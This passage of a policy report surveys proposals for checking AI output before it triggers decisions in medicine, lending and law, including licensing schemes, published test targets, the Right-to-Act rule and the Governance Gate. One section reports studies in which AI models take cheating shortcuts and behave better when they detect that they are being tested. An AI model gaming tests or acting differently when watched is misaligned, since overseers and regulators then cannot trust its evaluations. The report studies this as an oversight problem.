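An older case shows how investors can lose money when a firm finds an error and says nothing. A coding error in AXA Rosenberg's investment model disabled a component that helped to control risk. The SEC found that a senior official had learned of the error in 2009 and told colleagues to keep quiet about it and not fix it immediately. The firm told clients in 2010, and in 2011 it agreed to repay them $217 million and pay a $25 million penalty. Clients could easily have blamed their poor returns on the market, so they depended on the firm to disclose the error. The model was conventional software, but the same thing could happen with an AI adviser.

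## Proposals for what must be shown before AI output triggers action

Courts and regulators usually examine AI output after someone has acted on it. Researchers and industry groups have proposed conditions to check beforehand, but medicine, finance and law appear to have no accepted standard for when AI output may drive a decision. Even the need for human approval is unsettled. *Expert Consensus Best Practices for the Safe, Ethical, and Effective Design* (2025) reports no consensus that health chatbots can do clinical work without human oversight.

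The proposals include both system-level and output-level gates.

### Licensing AI in the way states license doctors

The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying lung lesions. A language model can do many tasks, and a finished product may combine one company's model with another's training and a third's add-ons, so it is unclear who answers to the regulator. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, therefore propose licensing such systems much as states license clinicians. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the steps:

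1. The system passes an examination for each skill it will use.
2. It completes a supervised pilot at an accredited health system, like a doctor's residency.
3. A licence states which tasks it may do, for which patients, and with how much autonomy.
4. Each hospital decides which of those tasks to allow, monitors the results and can switch the system off.
5. The developer reruns updated tests every year and reports clinical performance to a licensing board.
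6. The board can put the system on probation, demand changes or revoke the licence, and publishes what it did.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more specific proposal in April 2026. Bergman explained in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* that, to be licensed, a system would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence would last one or two years and cover defined tasks in one setting. In a rural clinic that has lost its doctors, for example, the system might take patients' histories and recommend next steps but leave prescribing to a clinician.

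The examination is the weakest part of both plans. In the Oxford study, models' exam scores poorly predicted how well their users did. An exam works for doctors partly because someone who can answer hard questions about appendicitis can usually also question a patient who leaves things out, but a model that can answer the same questions may not be able to do this. The supervised period tests the work itself, so its number of cases and pass mark matter more. Showing that the serious error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviewed cases without a serious error.

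The two plans also differ on what to license. Bressman's plan would give developers a licence for the base model, according to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*. Bergman argues that clinical risk arises where a clinic uses the model. His argument is stronger because the product built around a model can change the model's performance considerably, as GPT-5.4's results on health questions showed. Bressman's plan partly addresses this by having each hospital vet the system, but a small clinic may lack the staff to do that.

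Bressman and colleagues would make developers liable when a system has more autonomy, such as over lower-risk tasks. For higher-risk tasks, they would make the supervising clinician and the institution liable. This liability would give hospitals a reason to supervise carefully, but clinicians in experiments missed many planted errors. A hospital should have to measure what share of errors its clinicians catch before holding them responsible for what they approve.

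An editorial in the same journal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calls the proposal "a clever thought experiment". It warns that regulators would have to define who is responsible for a system and find enough expertise to judge it. No one has tried the whole scheme, but the narrow tasks and phased review in Utah's pilots resemble parts of it.

### Licensing any high-risk system before use

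*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes extending licensing well beyond medicine, to high-risk uses such as credit and legal interpretation. A system would be unlawful until its provider had shown that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. A public authority would judge the evidence, and the public could read at least a summary of it. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the providers of most systems on the high-risk list assess their own compliance.

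They argue for checking first because people come to depend on a system once it is in use. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT in 2023, some users were distressed. A regulator in that position must either let an unlawful system run or harm people by stopping it. A hospital could face the same choice if it had laid off radiologists because a program was reporting most of its X-rays.

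The five requirements do not specify how well a system must perform. "Accurate" could mean better than a specialist, better than an average professional or better than no help, and the argument about access depends on which standard is used. Malgieri and Pasquale would begin with the largest companies, and suggest that a provider might have to demonstrate basic fairness, accuracy and validity once its system affects more than a million people. A small regulator would then not have to judge every product at once, but the check would come too late to prevent much of the harm. If 1% of those million people suffered a serious error, 10,000 would be harmed before the check began. A program that reads X-rays from 40,000 different patients a year would take 25 years to reach the threshold.

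### Tests with published pass marks

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, has published numerical targets for one task. Its software compares a doctor's request for treatment with an insurer's rules for approving it in advance. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes these targets:

| What the test measures | Target |
|---|---|
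| Objective criteria in the insurer's policy that the software represents accurately | At least 90% |
| Questions outside its task that it rejects or redirects | At least 95% |
| Gap between groups of patients in how often a "meets the criteria" prediction is right | Review if above 5 percentage points |
| Payments made only after a successful appeal | No rise above the earlier rate |
| Risk score for each critical way it could fail | Below 100 out of 1,000 |

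These targets are much easier to enforce than a requirement to be "accurate", but software could meet some of them despite serious problems. It could omit two of a policy's 20 objective criteria and still meet the 90% target. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups meet the criteria, and the software recognises 90 in one group and 60 in the other. If 95% of its positive predictions are right in both groups, it meets the fairness target, even though four times as many eligible patients in the second group must wait for a manual review. CHAI also recommends comparing groups' delays and outcomes, but sets no target for either.

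The risk score multiplies three ratings from 1 to 10, for how severe a failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. A failure rated 10 for severity, 1 for frequency and 9 for detection scores 90 and passes. Insurers could therefore deploy software that might in rare cases contribute to a patient's death without anyone noticing the cause. A separate limit on severe failures that are hard to detect would prevent this.

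CHAI states that the model itself does not approve or deny anything, because the insurer's routing rules use its output. But if those rules automatically approve every request the model marks as meeting the criteria, its output determines those approvals. Developers and insurers run the tests themselves, and the framework sets targets but reports no results.

### Widening what a system may do, and narrowing it again

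Both medical licensing plans would give a system limited tasks at first and add more only as it performs well. Each addition needs its own evidence, as with the groups of medicines in Utah. A licence also needs a rule for taking tasks away, which is harder to apply once people check only a sample of cases.

Suppose a prescription system has an error rate of 1%, and physicians check 500 random cases a month and notice every error in them. They will find five errors a month on average. If ten errors in a month trigger a suspension, a system that hasn't changed will be suspended in about 3% of months. If the true error rate doubles, the chance of suspension in a given month is still only about 54%. Checking 1,000 cases and suspending the system at 17 errors raises that chance to about 78%, with slightly fewer false alarms. A regulator should therefore base the sample size on how quickly it needs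 to notice a decline, rather than on a fixed percentage of cases.

Permission can also depend on who is using the system. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, suggests certifying clinicians for each AI tool, including on when to override it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* adds that a competent user should recognise cases unlike those the system was built for, and record whether they relied on it or overrode it. Attending a course isn't enough to show competence, since the doctors in Pakistan who had taken one still followed many wrong recommendations. Certification should require clinicians to catch planted errors without rejecting too many correct outputs.

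### When the model changes after approval

A licence describes the tested system, which may differ from the one in use a month later. Mahajan and Bates (2025), in *Clinical artificial intelligence*, note that AI differs from earlier medical technologies because updates and changing conditions alter it. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, uses "compliance fiction" for the belief that a system that once passed an assessment still complies. Even an unchanged model can stop complying if people start using it for different questions.

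Annual retesting is too slow if a vendor updates its model every month, because it covers only one version in twelve. The rules can also change, as when an insurer revises its policy, and CHAI recommends measuring performance again when that happens.

A hospital could test each new version of an AI system on old cases before switching. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a similar method, which uses conversations from a recent deployment, with identifying details removed, to simulate how a new model would behave. If a hospital has 5,000 past prescription requests and the new version gives a different recommendation in 150, physicians could study those 150 closely instead of reading all 5,000. They would miss any error that both versions make, and old records don't include what a patient would have said if the new version had asked another question.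 But the comparison takes little enough work to repeat for every update.

### When a model behaves differently in a test

Testing before release is useful only if a system behaves similarly in use. Some recent models can detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

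A small experiment suggests how a test could mislead a regulator. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which took shortcuts in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. If a licence allowed shortcuts in up to 10% of cases, Fable 5.2 would have passed a test labelled as a benchmark and failed an unlabelled one. The results come from one environment, and the author calls them very tentative.

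Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and comparable real use, and found this for all six. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured made a large difference, improving its results when the description was correct and worsening them when it was wrong.

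Developers don't always publish what a regulator would need to correct for differences between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but offered little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. A regulator can't simply subtract a standard allowance from every test score, because the difference can go in either direction.

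These studies concern cheating and risky actions by AI agents, so the effect on a diagnosis or loan score may be smaller. A program that only classifies eye photographs also receives no prompt that could distinguish a test from ordinary work. A hospital could test a language model by running it silently on live cases for several weeks and comparing its answers with doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes. Nobody would act on its output, but the model would receive the same information as in normal use.

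### The Right-to-Act protocol

A system can pass every test and still produce a bad output. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, proposes a rule for each proposed decision, which he calls the Right-to-Act protocol. Let *a* be the decision, and let *C*₁ to *C*ₙ be the required conditions. Each condition *C*ᵢ(*a*) equals 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. The rule is:

*D*(*a*) = ALLOW if *C*ᵢ(*a*) = 1 for every *i*, and NON-ACTION otherwise

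Non-action can mean waiting, passing the case to a person or requesting more information. Lavi compares this with a scoring system, which gives each signal *x*ᵢ a weight *w*ᵢ, adds them up and acts if the total reaches a threshold *θ*:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ ≥ *θ*

Suppose a hospital's antibiotic assistant scores four signals: the diagnosis, the dose, the match with the guideline and the allergy check. Each has a weight of 0.25, and the threshold is 0.7. If the first three score 0.95 and the allergy check scores 0, the total is 0.7125 and the prescription goes ahead. Under Right-to-Act, the failed allergy check blocks the prescription, however high the other scores are.

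Lavi's proof generalises this example. If a decision fails one required condition but its other signals are strong enough to reach the threshold by themselves, the scoring system allows it and Right-to-Act blocks it, so the two are not equivalent. The proof works only if the other signals can reach the threshold without the failed one. If each of four yes-or-no conditions earns one point and the threshold is four, for example, the score gives the same results as Right-to-Act. In the conclusion, Lavi makes an exception for a score turned into a set of hard requirements. An institution that already uses a score can therefore keep it and make the essential conditions compulsory.

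Strict conditions also block sound outputs. If five independent conditions each pass 95% of sound outputs, together they pass 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Ten such conditions would pass about 60%. For five conditions together to pass 95%, each must pass about 99%.

Whether requiring all five conditions is worthwhile depends on how many wrong outputs they stop. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and each condition independently stops 30% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. About 735 right outputs and eight wrong ones pass, so the error rate among outputs that take effect falls from 5% to about 1.1%. People must handle the other 257 cases, of which about 16% are wrong, often enough for careful review to help. If right outputs that fail one condition tend to fail the others too, the conditions block fewer of them. At best, the same 5% of right outputs fail all five conditions, and the other 95%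 pass.

Lavi names categories of conditions, such as sufficient context, reversibility, justification and timing, but leaves each field to define them. Whether the rule protects anyone depends on those definitions. Software can reliably check whether a patient's allergy record exists, but deciding whether there is "sufficient context" requires judgement. If a language model makes that judgement and is wrong one time in ten, strict enforcement of the rule will still produce the wrong result in those cases.

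In his only case study, which is hypothetical, a platform wants to suspend an account it suspects of abuse but hasn't verified the context. Waiting does little harm there, but in a case like the New York tenant's, blocking a draft answer on the ninth of ten days could lead to her losing her home. The rule for non-action should therefore include a deadline and name someone who will take the case before that deadline passes.

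### The Governance Gate

Researchers at Reddit, a discussion site with thousands of separately moderated communities, have tested a gate on a large number of decisions. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, studied an AI model that proposed whether to remove or approve posts. A second AI model then checked whether the written rules supported each decision. The researchers used two measures:

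- The *Defensibility Index* is the share of decisions that the rules clearly or plausibly support.
- The *Ambiguity Index* is the share of decisions for which the rules could also support the opposite result.

The Governance Gate would let software act in a community only if the Defensibility Index was at least 0.90, the Ambiguity Index was at most 0.15, and at least 25 decisions were available to measure them. People would decide everything in communities that failed. Because the gate tests communities and doesn't check each output, an indefensible removal would still take effect in a community that had passed.

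They built these measures because agreement with people can be misleading. In 80.6% of 6,760 cases where the first model disagreed with human moderators, the second model judged the first model's decision defensible under the rules. Where the first model and the moderators agreed, it judged about 6% of decisions indefensible. This is another reason to doubt pass marks based only on agreement, such as those in Utah's pilot with Legion Health.

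On past decisions, the gate would have left 78.6% of cases to software and cut the share of indefensible decisions among them from 5.66% to 2.72%. The paper calls this a 64.9% reduction in risk, but the drop is 52%. The higher figure seems to measure the share of all indefensible decisions that the gate keeps from being automated. Without the gate, 10,000 decisions would include 566 indefensible ones. With it, software would make 7,860 decisions, including about 214 indefensible ones, or 62% fewer. The paper's results for looser and stricter thresholds also fit this measure if the original rate was about 6.1%.

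The gate would send 2,140 cases to people instead of software, including the other 352. Whether users are better off depends on how well people decide those cases, which the study did not measure.

The thresholds also need to be set carefully. Raising the minimum Defensibility Index from 0.85 to 0.90 changed nothing, because the limit on ambiguity had already excluded the same communities. Twenty-five decisions are also too few to judge a community reliably, because one in which 20% of decisions were indefensible would still have about a 10% chance of passing.

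Clearer rules can help a community pass the gate. The researchers checked the same 37,286 decisions from one community against three versions of its rules. With only the rules' headings, the Ambiguity Index was 18.2%, which would fail. It fell to 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with full explanations. An insurer or lender that wants to automate decisions could likewise start by writing clearer rules.

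The results may not transfer to medicine, finance or law, for several reasons. Moderators can justify removing a post by citing a written rule, but a diagnosis has to match the patient's actual condition. A missed tumour keeps growing, so the error is harder to undo than the removal of a post, which moderators can usually reverse. The measures also rely on an AI checker that the researchers compared with human ratings on only 30 cases. The checker had trouble when a decision cited a real rule but stretched it too far, a common error in legal arguments. O'Herlihy and Català note that lending or medical authorisation would need its own set of rules and precedents. Their gate has never controlled live decisions, even at Reddit.

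### Using AI to check and record outputs

Dussert's GovLLM software combines an overall score with hard minimums, which is a practical compromise. Several AI judges rate a model's answers on criteria such as data protection and transparency. Good ratings on one criterion can make up for small weaknesses on another, but a model that falls below the minimum on any criterion stops receiving requests. If the judges strongly disagree, the software sends the question to a person.

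The four small models used as judges in her test were not good enough to rely on. They matched human annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time on 49 cases, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Larger models might do better, but an institution would need to test them on its own criteria before letting them block or release anything.

In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) proposes that an AI judge turn every exchange between a professional and an AI system into a short record with eight fields: the task, the AI's conclusion, its stated reasons, the level of risk, how well the conclusion fits policy, how well evidence supports the reasons, whether the professional overrode the conclusion, and what they chose instead.

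In his example, an AI system recommends rejecting a mortgage because the applicant has a short employment history. The recommendation fits the lender's policy, but research shows that short employment is a weak predictor once income is stable. The low evidence score flags the case, the loan officer overrides the recommendation, and the system revises it to a conditional approval. Separating policy from evidence is useful here because a check against policy alone would have let the rejection stand.

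Such records could reveal that a bank's system often gives poorly supported reasons for one kind of applicant. But they can't show what share of errors the professional catches unless someone later establishes which outputs were wrong, and they don't show how long the professional spent on each case. The method needs a clear body of evidence, a written policy and accountable reviewers whose overrides the institution can see. Tempest-Walters leaves the method's reliability at scale to future tests.

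### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who checks | If a condition fails | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-style licence | Licensing board and hospitals | No licence, probation or suspension | Not as a whole |
| Licence for all high-risk AI | Public authority | The system stays unlawful | Not in this form |
| CHAI's insurance tests | Developer and insurer | Mostly further review | Targets published |
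| Right-to-Act | Depends on the institution | Wait, escalate or request information | One hypothetical case |
| Governance Gate | A second AI model | People decide that community's cases | Past decisions only |
| GovLLM | A panel of AI judges | The model stops receiving requests | 49 test cases |
| Eight-field record | An AI judge and a professional | The professional reviews the output | A small test of the judge |

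None of these proposals would be enough alone. Even with a licence in place, a patient's allergy record could be missing, and checking that record doesn't show that the system works. An institution could combine the proposals into ten conditions, though some are much better supported by evidence than others.

| Condition | What must hold | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The case is of a kind on which someone has tested the system | Moderate: accuracy and calibration vary between fields |
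| Evidence | A trial measured results in real use, including any human decisions | Strong: tests of AI alone poorly predicted users' results |
| Inputs | The essential facts are present and current | Moderate: missing facts caused errors, but the checks themselves need testing |
| Calibrated confidence | Measured accuracy on similar cases is above the threshold for acting | Strong in mathematics, but calibration can shift |
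| Reversibility | Someone can undo a mistake in time, or the other evidence is stronger | Mainly argument |
| Reviewer able to disagree | The reviewer has the time, facts and authority, and a measured catch rate, or a trial shows that the system works without one | Strong that weak review misses errors, limited on how to improve it |
| Reasons | The affected person can learn the true main reasons | Mainly legal and moral argument, since explanations did little to help reviewers |
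| Record | The institution keeps the inputs, output, model version and reviewer's actions | Court cases, but no trials |
| Appeal | Someone with authority will reconsider the decision | Limited, and few people may appeal |
| Liability | A named party accepts responsibility and can pay | Argument and a few interviews |

Checking all ten separately for every output would block too many sound outputs. An institution can settle the evidence, the appeal process and liability once, before using the system, and review them after each update. For each case, it would then mainly need to check whether the case is within scope, the inputs are complete, confidence is high enough and someone could undo a mistake. If each of these four checks independently passed 95% of sound cases, about 81% would pass all four.

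### Three outputs put through the checklist

The first output is the eye-screening system's advice that an adult with diabetes have another test in 12 months, after it found no more than mild disease in the photographs. The second is the bank's refusal of the applicant with a 9% chance of default, and a hurried clerk has signed it. The third is the legal software's advice to reject a $40,000 settlement because the claim is worth $55,000, and a busy lawyer has forwarded that advice to the client.

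| Condition | Eye result | Loan refusal | Settlement advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Met | Met | Unknown |
| Evidence | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Inputs | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Calibrated confidence | Met | Uncertain near the limit | Not met |
| Reversibility | Mostly met | Mostly met | Doubtful |
| Reviewer able to disagree | Trial without one | Not met | Not met |
| Reasons | Met | Met | Not met |
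| Record | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Appeal | Met | Depends on the country | Met |
| Liability | Met | Met | Met |
| **Result** | **Act** | **Ask for information** | **Use only as advice** |

The eye result is based on the assumption that the clinic keeps the photographs and lets the patient ask for a specialist. The system rejects photographs that are too poor to use, and its maker accepts liability. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* describes this kind of screening as a pioneering precedent for how to regulate, test and pay for autonomous medical AI.

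The clinic can calculate how reliable an all-clear is, so the system doesn't need to report its confidence. If one patient in ten has the disease and the system performs as it did in its trial, about 98.5% of its all-clears will be right. By the threshold formula, accepting an all-clear is the better choice unless missing the disease is more than about 64 times as harmful as an unnecessary referral. No doctor reviews the result, so a checklist that always required a reviewer would block one of the best-tested systems in medicine. The condition therefore accepts a trial of the system working alone instead. A clinic that replaced the system with a general-purpose chatbot would need new evidence, even if the chatbot could also read eye photographs.

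The loan refusal fails because its inputs may be out of date. The model counted both high card balances and a loan taken out last month, but the applicant may have used that loan to pay off her cards, and card data can be weeks old. If her balances are now low, the same model puts her chance of default at 4%, well below the bank's 8% limit. The clerk didn't notice because he barely looked at the file. Under Right-to-Act, the bank would ask her what the loan was for and request a current card statement before deciding. This would take a few days and could turn a wrong refusal into a loan. If her balances are still high, the bank should have a trained reviewer consider the rest of her file, and it should be able to show how well its model predicts defaults among people close to the limit.

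The settlement advice has the most problems. The single figure of $55,000 could mean that the client will almost certainly receive about that much, or that she has an even chance of $110,000 or nothing. Someone who needs money for rent next month might sensibly take $40,000 over the gamble. The software has no information about her rent, and the letter doesn't mention that software produced the valuation. Once she refuses, the insurer may not repeat its offer. The lawyer would be liable for careless advice, but the client would have to prove that a better lawyer would have got her more.

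The lawyer can still use the output. He could have the software list the past cases behind its estimate, check whether they involved similar injuries in the same state, and work out a range of likely results. He could then ask the client how soon she needs the money and how much risk she can accept. The valuation would be one of several reasons for his recommendation, and she would know what the valuation was.
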